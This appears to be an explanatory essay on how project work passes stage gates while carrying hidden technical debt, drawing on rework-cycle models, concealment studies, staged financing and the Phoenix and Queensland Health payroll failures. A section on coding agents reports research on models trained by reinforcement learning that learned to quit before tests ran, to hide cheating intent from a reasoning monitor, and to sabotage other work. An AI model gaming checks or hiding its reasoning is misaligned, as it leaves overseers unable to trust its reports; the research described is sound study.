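# Work that passes intermediate gates while accumulating hidden technical debt

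## Gates, exit criteria and hidden technical debt

Long projects, such as building a spacecraft or a government payment system, usually proceed in stages. A gate is a check between stages, where someone decides whether the work may continue, whether the contractor gets paid, or whether the customer accepts the work. The exit criterion is the stated condition the work must meet to pass. Technical debt is a software developers' term for a shortcut that helps now but makes later work cost more. The debt is hidden when the gate does not detect it and nobody has told the people who rely on the gate's result. They then start the next stage from work that is in worse condition than they believe.

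### Gates and exit criteria

In product development, the term "gate" is associated with Stage-Gate, a method for managing new products that Robert Cooper devised in the 1980s. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, each preceded by a gate that serves as both a quality check and a decision to invest or stop. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide from a British innovation network, gives an example in which a team must submit a forecast of market growth, and the criterion is a projected compound rate of 6% or better. The project then continues with more money, goes back for more work, or ends. The criterion applies to the forecast, not to actual growth, so an optimistic spreadsheet meets it as well as a sound one does.

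Engineering organisations work in much the same way. Under *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, a designated official determines at a "Key Decision Point" whether a project is ready for the next phase. NASA's guidance for software projects, *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, gives long lists of criteria for the reviews along the way. At the software requirements review, for example, the panel must agree that the requirements are clear, complete, consistent, feasible, traceable and testable. The panel can judge only documents at that point, because nobody has written the program yet.

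This is one reason an exit criterion is always a sample of what the finished work must do. Another is that there are too many possible cases to test. A program that adds two whole numbers of up to ten digits has 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take more than 3,000 years to try them all. Real systems also have to cope with years of use and with situations nobody has thought of. NASA engineers, for example, often test in a "relevant environment", which the agency defines as a specific subset of real operating conditions, chosen to stress the riskiest features of the design. A well-chosen sample can be very informative, but it becomes less so when the people doing the work tailor the work to the sample.

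In software, much of the checking consists of automated tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. A regression test checks that behaviour established earlier still works. A held-out test is one that whoever wrote the program could not see while writing it. Passing held-out tests is better evidence that the program works, because a program can pass tests its writer has seen by handling only those cases. Both kinds of test still cover only a sample of what the program might have to do, and regression tests protect only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

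### Technical debt

The debt metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short conference report on a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, as long as the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite. Every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham wrote that immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", so it can pass a customer acceptance gate while still carrying debt.

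In 2016 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, agreed on a more exact definition of technical debt (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016, *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering*). Technical debt consists of "design or implementation constructs that are expedient in the short term" but can make future changes more costly or impossible. It is an "actual or contingent liability", so the cost may be certain or may depend on events. The definition covers only effects on the system's internal qualities, chiefly how easily people can maintain it and develop it further. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) kept this wording and added that teams must manage the debt however the code came about, including code from AI tools.

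An example illustrates the financial terms. Suppose a shop commissions an ordering program, and the developers, in a hurry, copy the rule for delivery charges into six places in the code instead of writing it once. This saves two days, and every order still comes out right. Those two days are the initial principal. Whenever the shop changes its charges, a developer has to find and edit all six copies, which takes a day longer than editing one. With two changes a year, the extra work adds up to four days after two years, twice the time saved, and the six copies are still there. The 2016 seminar called this extra work recurring interest. Suppose the team has also built a phone app on top of the old code. The app took longer to write because of the copies, which is accruing interest, and it added four more of them. A proper repair would now take three days, which is the current principal. If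 the shop then makes delivery permanently free, the interest stops, even though nobody has repaid the principal.

Specialists disagree about how broadly to define technical debt. Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya (2012), in *Technical Debt*, wanted to reserve the term for "the invisible result of past decisions", which excludes defects and missing features because users can see them. At the 2016 seminar Bill Curtis, of the software analysis firm CAST, reported that most people in industry use it for any flaw that somebody will have to correct. The wider usage is more helpful for work at gates. Users can see that a function is missing when they try to use it, but an official who approves a payment based on a milestone report may never try. A missing function can therefore stay hidden at a gate, as an awkward piece of code can.

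### When the debt is hidden

A shortcut becomes hidden debt when the work meets the exit criterion, some of the burden passes to a later stage, and the people who rely on the gate's result do not know about the shortcut.

The requirement that the work meet the criterion excludes work that fails it and work that is exempt from it. If the ordering program gets the test orders wrong, the gate has worked and the developers have an ordinary repair to make. NASA can exempt a project from a requirement by granting a "deviation", a documented authorisation. A project that proceeds under a deviation has not met the requirement, and the exemption is on record.

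The requirement that a shortcut cause problems later excludes the many shortcuts that never do. It also excludes debt that a team repays before the gate, which is roughly how Cunningham thought teams should use debt.

Declared debt, meaning a shortcut that the people who will have to deal with it have recorded and accepted, does not count as hidden. NASA's rules allow for it. A review can close with open "liens" (unresolved items) as long as there is an adequate and timely plan for closing them and the responsible official signs a memo. The memo does not make the work more complete, but it lets those who inherit the work budget for the remainder. Debt can also be hidden from some people and not others, as when all the developers know about a shortcut but nobody who pays for the project does. Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, observes that business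 managers see the time pressure that causes debt and the missed deadlines that result from it, but not the debt itself.

### Hard cases

Engineers often agree to build an incomplete prototype. NASA uses the word "breadboard" for a low-fidelity unit that demonstrates function without regard to form or fit, and reviewers should not treat it as evidence of performance in operation. There is no hidden debt as long as everyone understands this. *What is technical debt* (2015), from 18F, a digital team in the US government, advises that a team that keeps an experimental feature must finish it. If the prototype becomes part of the product unfinished and the next gate passes it as ordinary work, the project has hidden debt even though nobody lied.

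A debt register lists known technical debts. For each debt, Wiese suggests recording the effort needed to remove it, whether that effort will grow, how often the debt causes extra work, and how much extra work it causes each time. For example, a workaround that takes 15 minutes a day adds up to about 62 hours over 250 working days, whereas a production error that takes four hours to fix once a quarter adds up to 16 hours a year. A registered debt is declared if the people who will have to do the extra work have read and accepted the entry. It is only partly declared when a team opens a separate ticket for testing so that the feature's ticket can close, a practice Wiese lists as a warning sign. The missing test is recorded, but anyone who counts closed features will think the feature is finished.

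Suppose a developer types a minus sign instead of a plus in code that no test reaches. The work passes, someone will have to fix the error later, and nobody knows about it. The bug is undiscovered rework (work counted as done that will have to be redone). It is not technical debt, because the developer took no shortcut, since the right sign would have taken just as long to type. But if the developer left that code untested to save an afternoon, the missing test is a shortcut. It is hidden debt even if the code turns out to be correct, because the next person to change the code must either write the test or work without it.

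**Untidy code that works.** In the 2025 manifesto, Avgeriou and colleagues argue that an issue which incurs no interest is not technical debt, even if an automated checker flags it. Ugly code is therefore not debt if it is in a system that its owners will soon retire and nobody will modify. But at the gate, people may not know which code they will need to change. The word "contingent" in the Dagstuhl definition covers this case, because untidy code in a part that may well change is a liability whose size depends on future plans.

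**A false demonstration.** The developers show the shop's owner a screen with the correct delivery charge on it, having typed in the figure beforehand. The owner approves payment without knowing that somebody still has to write the calculation. Even if the contract called for a calculation, a criterion is only as strong as the check that somebody actually carries out, and here the owner only looked at the screen. This is hidden debt, and probably a breach of contract too.

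Wiese lists "I forgot to expand it back then" among the remarks that tend to reveal old debt. A shortcut's classification doesn't change when its author forgets it, because the author's memory is not one of the three conditions. But the debt becomes harder to find, because there is nobody left to ask.

### Whether intent matters

A false demonstration is a deception only if the presenter means to mislead. If the presenter sincerely believed that the figure on the screen came from a live calculation, because a colleague had set it up, the demonstration is a mistake, but the calculation is still missing. If hidden debt required deliberate concealment, a shortcut would oddly stop being hidden debt on the day its author forgot about it, even though the code had not changed. Whether the prototype and the register entry count as hidden debt depends on who knows about them. For the untidy code,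 it depends on whether anyone will have to do extra work later, and for the bug, on whether anyone saved effort.

In *Technical Debt Quadrant*, Fowler (2009) reports that the programmer known as Uncle Bob thinks a mess is not a debt and that the term should apply only to considered decisions. Fowler disagrees, and classifies debt as prudent or reckless and as deliberate or inadvertent. Even excellent teams take on prudent, inadvertent debt, because it can take a year of programming to learn what the design should have been.

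Fowler seems to be right that intent doesn't matter to whoever inherits the work. The shop's next developer has to write the same calculation whether the last one lied, made a mistake or forgot. If the definition of debt depended on motive, the developer would have to work out what the last one was thinking before estimating the work left to do. Intent does matter when looking for debt, however. Someone who knowingly took a shortcut can say where it is, if it is safe to do so. This is a practical reason for the emphasis Avgeriou and colleagues placed in 2025 on people being able to discuss debt without fear for their careers. And someone who set out to satisfy the gate with as little effort as possible will have cut corners where the gate does not test, so passing results are weaker evidence about the untested work than they would be if the faults had fallen at random.

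### Coding agents and checkpoints

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code. It takes a task in ordinary language, reads and edits files, runs commands, and feeds the results back into the model to choose the next step, with little or no human help. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agentic system: a model, a planning and control loop, an interface for calling tools, memory, layers for evaluation and safety, and a way to pass problems to a human. People disagree about whether such a system can intend to deceive, but one can identify hidden debt in its code without resolving that question.

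On a long task each change builds on earlier ones, so supervisors check the work at intermediate gates, also called checkpoints. They rarely have time to check everything. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) cite a compiler project at the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude added nearly 500,000 lines of code within a few weeks. They think it unlikely that all code produced this fast gets a thorough human review. If we assume for illustration that an expert could read 300 lines an hour, half a million lines would take about 1,670 hours, or about ten months of full-time reading. In practice, then, automated tests have to do most of the checking, and the expert reads a sample.

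## Why a gate can reward leaving work undone

When a project manager reports that a job is 90% done, the figure normally counts every task that somebody has finished once. Some of those tasks contain mistakes or omissions that nobody has noticed yet, so real progress is lower than reported. Gate reviewers usually see only the reported figure, so a team that doesn't look for its own flaws can get through sooner than an equally skilled team that does.

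### The rework cycle

The usual model of this gap came from a dispute over naval ships. In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding, part of Litton Industries, claimed $500 million from the US Navy for overruns on two ship programmes. Kenneth Cooper, a consultant (not the Robert Cooper who devised Stage-Gate), led development of a computer simulation to work out how much of the overrun came from the Navy's own delays and design changes. Cooper's *Naval Ship Production* (1980) reports that the Navy agreed in June 1978 to pay $447 million out of court. The modelling began in 1976 and, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute*, introduced the "rework cycle" that project models have used since.

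In the rework cycle, tasks start in a pool of work to do. Workers complete some of them correctly, and these need no further work. The flawed ones go into a pool of undiscovered rework. *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) points out that traditional reporting systems count these flawed tasks as done. Eventually a tester, or someone whose own work depends on the task, finds the flaw, and the task returns to the pool of work to do. If the repair is also flawed, the task goes through the cycle again.

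The help pages of Vensim, a program for building simulations, express this in a few equations. Let p be the number of tasks the team completes per month, q the fraction it completes correctly, and T the average number of months before somebody finds a flaw. Undiscovered rework, U, then changes at the rate

dU/dt = (1 − q)p − U/T

Here (1 − q)p is the flawed work the team adds each month, and U/T is the flawed work people find each month. Correct work grows by qp a month. Reported progress is correct work plus U, so it grows by p − U/T a month and exceeds real progress by U.

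Suppose a job has 100 tasks and the team completes ten a month, seven of them correctly. If nobody finds any flaws until the end, the team reports 100% completion after ten months, though only 70 tasks are correct. It then has to redo the other 30. At the same error rate, nine of those go wrong, then 2.7 of the nine, and so on. The total effort is 100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7 + … = 100/0.7, or about 143 tasks.

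If people find flaws along the way, the gap at the gate shrinks, but the team gets there later:

| Average time to find a flaw | Month when the team reports 100% | Tasks really done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.9 | 97 |
| 3 months | 13.0 | 91 |
| 6 months | 12.1 | 84 |
| No flaws found before the gate | 10.0 | 70 |

All four teams work at the same speed, make mistakes at the same rate and will eventually have to do 143 tasks' worth of work. Yet the team that finds its flaws within a month reports completion almost four months after the team that finds none. If the customer pays on reported completion, the team with the most work left gets paid first.

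In practice, late discovery also adds work, because people build on the flawed tasks in the meantime. *Project Dynamics* (Lyneis, 2012), an MIT lecture, simulates a project of 1,000 tasks with a normal q of 0.85 and a normal output of one task per person per month. The simple formula gives about 1,176 person-months. The simulated project takes 1,570, partly because in the model undiscovered errors cause new errors in later work.

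In a follow-up paper, *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper (1993) gave estimates of q from dozens of development projects, ranging from below 0.1 to 0.9. Commercial software needed the least rework, from a little to one and a half full rounds, while design work on military aerospace projects typically went through at least four rounds. People usually took between a quarter and three quarters of the scheduled design time to discover a flaw. Cooper acknowledges that troubled projects are overrepresented in these figures, since managers rarely call in consultants for projects that run smoothly.

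One of Cooper's clients had a project with 1,000 staff that seemed to be about 70% complete. A year later, it still seemed to be about 70% complete, and the client called this the "Lost Year". Cooper estimated that the project had actually gone from about 30% to about 60% complete that year, mostly because the staff found and corrected work that the reports had already counted as complete.

In the equations, reported progress grows by p − U/T, so it stalls when people find old flaws as fast as the team completes tasks. Suppose the team with 30 undiscovered flawed tasks adds tests that cut the time to find a flaw to three months, while there is still other work to do. The team completes ten tasks a month, but ten earlier ones come back, so reported progress stops growing even though seven of the ten new tasks are done correctly. A manager whose bosses look only at reported progress will seem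 to be failing just when the new tests start finding flaws sooner.

The reports in this account are wrong because they include unfinished tasks that people sincerely believe are done. These honest mistakes alone can cause a long delay near the end. Cooper notes that an honest manager might well report 90% when the real figure is 75% or 80%.

### The 90% syndrome

Project researchers use the term "90% syndrome" for projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and finish after roughly twice the planned time. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), Ford and Sterman report a senior manager's statement that products at the company took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

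Ford and Sterman followed two chip projects, which they called Python and Rattlesnake, at a leading semiconductor firm. Rattlesnake had a 34-week schedule in which each phase passed its work to the next once, with nothing coming back. By week 34 the project was apparently 79% complete. Then prototype tests revealed major problems, and after the designers revised the chip, tests on a second prototype revealed more. The project finished in week 81. Python kept close to its 39-week schedule for the first 20 weeks and was 73% complete by the deadline. Its progress then slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9%, and it finished in week 69. Neither project reached 90% on time, so the name "90% syndrome" describes the shape of the progress curve better than the percentages.

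Firms and researchers tend to blame such delays on a shortage of staff. Ford and Sterman built a simulation to test whether the delays would happen even with plenty of staff. In it, each phase of a project (product definition, design, prototype testing and so on) has its own rework cycle, and flawed work can pass from one phase to the next. When somebody later finds the flaw, people from both phases have to agree on a remedy, the originating phase has to redo the task, and the later phases have to redo any work based on it.

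The simulation also covers "concurrent development", the practice of starting one phase before the previous one has finished. In the base case, fitted to Python, the staff did work equal to 155% of the project's scope, and 5% of the scope still contained errors when the product reached the customer. With 50% more overlap, the project took 22% less time, but the share of the scope with errors rose to 6.7%. Managers who measured only the finishing date would have seen an improvement. The errors rose because staff in the later phases worked from less complete information and had done more work by the time anyone could find a mistake.

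### The liars' club

In the basic rework cycle, someone who finds a flaw reports it. In a 1999 working paper, Ford and Sterman gave finding an error and reporting it separate rates, because engineers often have reasons to wait. At one electronics company, design engineers regularly held back problems to avoid the paperwork for an engineering change. A manager at a car maker described a rule that nobody should mention a problem before having a solution. At a large defence contractor, people called the weekly meeting of team leaders "the liars' club". Each leader was hiding that their part of the system was late and hoping someone else would have to admit to a delay first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, and the others could catch up without blame.

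Ford and Sterman, in *The Liar's Club* (2003), added this behaviour to their simulation of Python. When workers in a phase find tasks that need rework, they acknowledge only a fraction of them, then approve the rest and pass them on as finished. Concealment in the model therefore works like poor quality control. Some known flaws go on to the next phase, even though the workers make no more mistakes than before and the project has no more tasks.

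To match the history of the Python chip project, Ford and Sterman estimated that staff in the definition, design and prototype phases hid half the rework they found. They assumed that the final testers hid nothing and found every detectable error. Testers cannot detect some mistakes in the product definition, because a chip can meet its specification even when the specification isn't what the customer wanted.

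In the simulation, total effort was 134% of the project's scope with no concealment and 200% with full concealment. The errors left in the released product rose from under 1% of scope to 6.8%. With full concealment, reported progress was faster for most of the original schedule, then fell for ten weeks as testers found what people in the other phases had hidden. The project finished 38 weeks late, 15 weeks later than it did without concealment.

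Even with complete honesty, the simulated project ran about 23 weeks late. The original plan allowed no time for repeated work, and a schedule like that will fail however honestly people report. In the worst case, concealment accounts for less than half of the delay but nearly all of the released errors. Half concealment does much of that damage, since the base case already had errors in 5% of its scope.

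These simulations are calibrated to one project, and Ford and Sterman estimated the amount of concealment rather than counting hidden problems. The simulated curve closely fits Python's real one, which shows that concealment on this scale could have produced the delay, but other combinations of mistakes and slow discovery might fit as well. Their interviews are good evidence that engineers in several industries hide problems, but it remains unclear how often they do so or how much this harms a typical project.

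Ford and Sterman explain the silence with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players are managers of different phases, who "cooperate" by keeping quiet about each other's problems and "defect" by exposing them. Ford and Sterman describe the payoffs only as large or small gains and losses, so the numbers below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

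| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob exposes Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps quiet** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Ann exposes Bob** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Ann and Bob both keep quiet about each other's problems, the schedule stands and neither gets the blame. If only Ann speaks up, the schedule slips because of Bob, and Ann gains time to fix her own problems unnoticed. If both speak up, management is angry with both. In a single meeting, Ann does better by exposing Bob whatever he does, because her payoff is 3 instead of 1 if he keeps quiet and −2 instead of −3 if he speaks up.

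The game so far predicts that the managers will accuse each other. But they will meet again next week, and Bob can retaliate. Suppose both keep quiet until one exposes the other, after which each exposes the other at every meeting. Let d be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Silence is worth 1/(1 − d) to Ann on average. Exposing Bob is worth 3 now and −2 at each later meeting, or 3 − 2d/(1 − d) in total. Silence is worth more when d is above 0.4, and d is close to 1 for colleagues who expect to work together for years.

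The players' cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma harms the company, so Ford and Sterman want managers to encourage defection, whereas most writing about the dilemma looks for ways to help players cooperate. But a manager who admits only to problems in their own phase takes the blame and gains nothing, so the company would have to change the payoffs to make early disclosure worthwhile. Companies often encourage concealment instead. Ford and Sterman found that managers who conceal problems successfully tend to be promoted, and that some senior staff respond to delays with tighter schedules and angrier meetings.

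### Investors who can walk away

Economists have studied the same problem between founders and investors. Venture capitalists often fund young companies in stages, looking at early results to decide whether to put in more money or shut the project down. This gate is meant to protect them from spending everything on a failure.

Cornelli and Yosha point out in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003) that an investor's right to walk away also gives the founder a reason to make early results look better than they are, which they call window dressing. For example, a founder might offer steep discounts to bring next quarter's sales forward. This raises sales at the gate but leaves the company's long-term prospects the same or worse. Using an earlier version of the model in *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they concluded that a founder with an ordinary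 mixture of debt and shares will always window-dress.

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, a loan that the investor can exchange for a large part of the company's shares. If the early results look bad, the investor may close the company. If they look very good, the investor may convert the loan, leaving the founder with a much smaller share. Suppose window dressing raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth $1 million to the founder. Suppose it also raises the chance of conversion by 20 points, and conversion costs the founder $600,000. On average, the founder gains $100,000 from the first effect and loses $120,000 from the second, so showing the true figures is the better choice. In their model, an investor who sets the terms correctly can remove the reason for window dressing altogether.

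Adding gates does not always add deception. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds that staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than providing all the money at once. What a founder does in early rounds also affects later ones, so manipulation tends to persist. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) reaches a similar result for two rounds, and adds that anti-fraud measures have more effect in the first. Either result is plausible. A founder who raises all the money at once has only one chance to exaggerate, but a lot depends on it. With two rounds, less may depend on each, but a founder who exaggerated in the first has to meet that figure in the second.

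The convertible security also has a weakness when success depends on how hard the founder works. It discourages window dressing by taking part of the company away from a founder whose results look good, and a founder who expects that has less reason to earn good results honestly. Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, therefore considers paying founders who fail. In the main version of Laux's model the investors can replace a founder whose early results are poor. If the founder works hard, there is a probability a that they turn out to be good at running the company. Let B be the value they place on staying in charge, Y the payment they get if the investors remove them, and k a measure of how costly it is to manipulate the results. The chance that a founder who is bad at the job will nevertheless show good results is

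m = (1 − a)(B − Y)/k

In Laux's numerical example, a is 0.6, B is 2 and k is 1.6. With no exit payment, m is 0.5, so half of the unsuitable founders get through. With a payment of 2, founders lose nothing by leaving and m is zero. But the payment reduces what investors receive. A founder who needs to raise 4.78 can offer at most about 1.39 and still attract investors, which leaves m at roughly 0.15.

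Laux extends the argument to staged funding, where investors decide whether to put in more money. A larger next investment leaves less for exit payments and leads the founder to manipulate the results more, so the gate is least reliable when the most money depends on it.

These results all come from models in which founders calculate exactly what suits them. There is some evidence from real investment decisions, but it concerns investors rather than founders. Venture capitalists have to raise new funds periodically, and potential contributors look at how the current fund is doing. *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* finds that venture capitalists put off revealing bad news about their investments until they have raised the next fund, after which write-offs double. Funds with long track records do this too, so experience on either side of the gate doesn't seem to prevent it.

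### Agents without careers

Every argument so far depends on people who stand to lose something if they fail. A coding agent has no salary, reputation or shares to lose, but developers commonly train the models inside such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program marks each attempt, often by running automated tests, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can produce the same behaviour as a career incentive without the agent wanting anything, but only under certain conditions.

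Training makes shortcuts more common only if the model sometimes takes them and they pass the tests more often than honest attempts do. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts are shortcuts, which always pass, and that 40% of its honest attempts pass. Suppose also that the developers use a very simple form of training, in which they train the model to imitate only the attempts that passed. Out of 100 attempts, all 5 shortcuts and 38 of the 95 honest attempts pass, so shortcuts make up about 12% of what the model imitates. If the honest pass rate stays the same, that share rises to 25% after the second round, 45% after the third and 67% after the fourth.

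Honest attempts usually get better with training, which weakens the argument. Once the model can solve the task properly every time, shortcuts have no advantage, so their share stops growing. It doesn't fall, though, because both get the same score. If the model never takes shortcuts, training has none to reinforce.

Better tests also change the result. In this example, shortcuts lose their advantage once the tests catch more than 60% of them, because they then pass less often than honest work. On a task so hard that only 5% of honest attempts succeed, the tests would have to catch more than 95%. Harder tasks therefore need better tests, but thorough tests for hard tasks are usually difficult to write.

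*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that training rewards can have this effect. It describes a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. Because of a fault in the setup, a program could quit before all the tests had run and still count as a success. The model came to write programs that did so across many tasks. The developers wanted working code but rewarded a passing result, and the fault allowed code to pass without working.

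MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks Anthropic had used in real training, and the model began to cheat. Because the researchers supplied the cheats, the experiment shows that rewards can make a model use a shortcut it already knows more often, but it is weaker evidence about how often a model would discover one by itself.

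The argument matters to someone using a finished agent only if the behaviour carries over from training to ordinary work, where there are no rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the effects did spread beyond the training tasks. For instance, their model sometimes tried to sabotage other programming work. But when they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating there without developing the wider misbehaviour. How far a habit spreads seems to depend on the details of the training, so a reward that favours shortcuts doesn't by itself determine how an agent will behave on a customer's project.

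Agents differ from people in other ways too. The liars' club relies on colleagues who expect to meet again and fear retaliation, whereas an agent can leave work undone when working alone. A founder can work out what a new contract means for them and respond straight away, but a trained agent may keep its habits when the incentives change. Its users may then need to check its work more closely or ask its developers to train it differently.

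Developers could, however, create a counterpart to Laux's exit payment by giving an agent partial credit for reporting honestly that it couldn't finish. Such a report usually scores zero in training, the same as any other failure. If it earned half marks, the average honest attempt in the first example, where 40% pass, would score 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the tests would need to catch just over 30% of shortcuts to put them at a disadvantage. The risk is that the model would learn to give up on tasks it could have solved with more effort, much as a generous exit payment can make a founder less eager to succeed.

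Penalizing models for revealing problems can backfire, as it does with engineers. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Baker and colleagues used a second model to check that reasoning for signs of cheating. This worked well when they only monitored the reasoning. When they also lowered the score for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model cheated less at first. With enough training, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer mentioned the intention in its reasoning.

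## Deferring the hard part in contracts and public IT projects

A team can pass a gate by leaving the hard part of the work for later. Developers may do the easy tasks first and get credit for them, or managers may move difficult functions to a later release. The customer and the supplier may agree to regrade serious defects as minor so that the work meets the exit criterion. The customer may also grant conditional acceptance, taking unfinished work in return for a promise to fix it. A deferral usually leaves a written record, but the people it later affects may never see that record.

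### Equal credit for unequal tasks

Suppose a payroll program needs 100 functions. Eighty are simple and take a developer one day each. The other 20, such as recalculating months of past pay after a promotion, take 16 days each. The whole job is 80 + 320 = 400 days of work. If the managers give equal credit for every finished function, reported progress depends heavily on where the team starts:

| Days worked | Share of effort spent | Reported progress, easy functions first | Reported progress, hard functions first |
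|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 160 | 40% | 85% | 10% |
| 320 | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On day 80, the team that started with the easy functions has finished 80% of the functions but still has 80% of the effort ahead. Its measured progress then slows, as in the 90% syndrome, even though every function it has counted works and needs no rework.

Managers could give credit for effort instead, and both teams would report 20% on day 80. But that requires estimates, and people tend to underestimate hard tasks. If they expected each hard function to take eight days instead of 16, they would estimate the whole job at 240 days and report 33% progress on day 80.

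Equal credit also distorts payment. If the customer pays $4,000 per function, the supplier earns $4,000 a day for the first 80 days and $250 a day for the remaining 320. By day 80 the supplier has a strong incentive to ask for more money or a smaller job. If the customer agrees to move the 20 hard functions to a second release, the first release is immediately 100% complete with no further coding.

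### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The new system, Phoenix, was a commercial payroll program that IBM adapted for Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that administers federal pay. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the problems began with the budget. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees spending, had approved C$155 million to build and introduce the software, but in spring 2012 IBM estimated the cost at C$274 million.

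The department didn't consider asking for more money. The three executives in charge worked with IBM to fit the project within the approved budget by deferring or removing more than 100 important functions. One was processing retroactive pay, such as the extra money owed to someone who has been standing in for a superior. The executives planned to add these functions only after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix.

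The department had listed 984 functions that pay staff would need from the start. The Auditor General of Canada checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. About 16 of the other 81 had failed the department's tests, and nobody had retested them. Roughly 41% of the checked functions were therefore either missing or had failed their last test. The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Those defects were a strong reason to hold the pilot, since pilots are meant to find such problems.

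The executives had a good deal of control over the gate before the launch. Government guidance recommended an independent review once development was complete, but S.i. Systems, a consultancy, finished its review in January 2016, while testing was still going on. The executives had helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, although they had significant concerns about security, contingency plans and future upgrades.

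The Treasury Board's secretariat had meanwhile hired another consultancy, Gartner, which warned on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner advised starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. On 18 February they told the Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February and in the other 67 in April.

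By April 2017, about 51% of employees had errors in their pay, up from 30% a year earlier. That June, unsettled underpayments and overpayments totaled more than C$520 million, and over 494,500 pay requests were pending.

Deferral made these problems worse because the government had planned its staffing around the missing automation. It had eliminated about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs and hired 460 advisers at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Each was supposed to handle 400 employees' files once Phoenix arrived, but in July 2015, on the old system, each was handling about 150. At that rate, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers for its 184,000 files, roughly as many as the government had cut. The Auditor General of Canada found that leaving out functions such as retroactive pay increased both errors and the backlog. But deferral does not account for all of the backlog, which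 had started growing before Phoenix because many of the new advisers were inexperienced.

Phoenix's technical debt was hidden from most of the people it affected. The department did not tell the Treasury Board what it had dropped, and it never gave the other departments a complete list of functions to check against their needs. It disclosed some of the debt on 29 January 2016, when its representatives told more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers that Phoenix had over 100 outstanding defects, but assured them that staff could handle these manually. The officials at the meeting had no power to challenge the launch, and nobody asked them to accept the debt.

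These findings come from the Auditor General of Canada, and the management of the audited bodies confirmed that the facts were accurate. The Auditor General did not accuse the executives of trying to deceive anyone, and questioned whether they fully understood the problems.

### Queensland Health

Executives in Canada reduced what the system had to do, while the customer and supplier in the Australian state of Queensland changed what counted as a pass.

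IBM was also the contractor in Queensland. In December 2007 it agreed to supply payroll and other systems to several state departments, starting with a payroll system for Queensland Health, the public health service, by 31 July 2008. The payroll system went live on 14 March 2010, after ten abandoned attempts. Chesterman (2013), a retired judge who could summon witnesses and documents, set out how this happened in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* and found some of the testimony evasive or dishonest.

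The main gate was user acceptance testing, in which the customer tries the system on its own kind of work. The test plan graded defects by severity. A Severity 1 defect stopped a component or the whole application from working and had no workaround. Severity 2 covered major components that did not work and any incorrect pay. Severity 3 covered minor faults that staff could work around. The system could leave the testing stage only when it had no unresolved Severity 1 or 2 defects.

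The third round of tests, which ended in August 2009, found 691 Severity 2 defects. The fourth found 805, along with 14 at Severity 1. IBM's witnesses pointed out that some reports were duplicates or false alarms, and one put these at about 24% of the Severity 2 defects across all rounds. Taking 24% off the fourth round's 805 would still leave about 610.

The system advanced partly because Queensland Health, IBM and CorpTech, the state's technology agency, agreed in July 2009 to move a number of defects from Severity 2 to Severity 3. The system was not allowed to enter the next stage with any Severity 2 defects. The memorandum recording the change gave no reason for it beyond the agreement itself. At the inquiry, an official who had sent the memorandum said he had relied on the working group that assessed the defects. Eleven Severity 2 defects still remained when the fourth round began, and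 the project's managers let the system proceed anyway.

IBM then gave notice that it could not deliver a system free of Severity 2 defects by 18 December. It blamed unresolved defects in other suppliers' work and disagreements over grading, among other things. On 24 December a contract amendment, Change 208, replaced the ban on these defects with a requirement for "a comprehensive management plan" and deemed the system to have passed.

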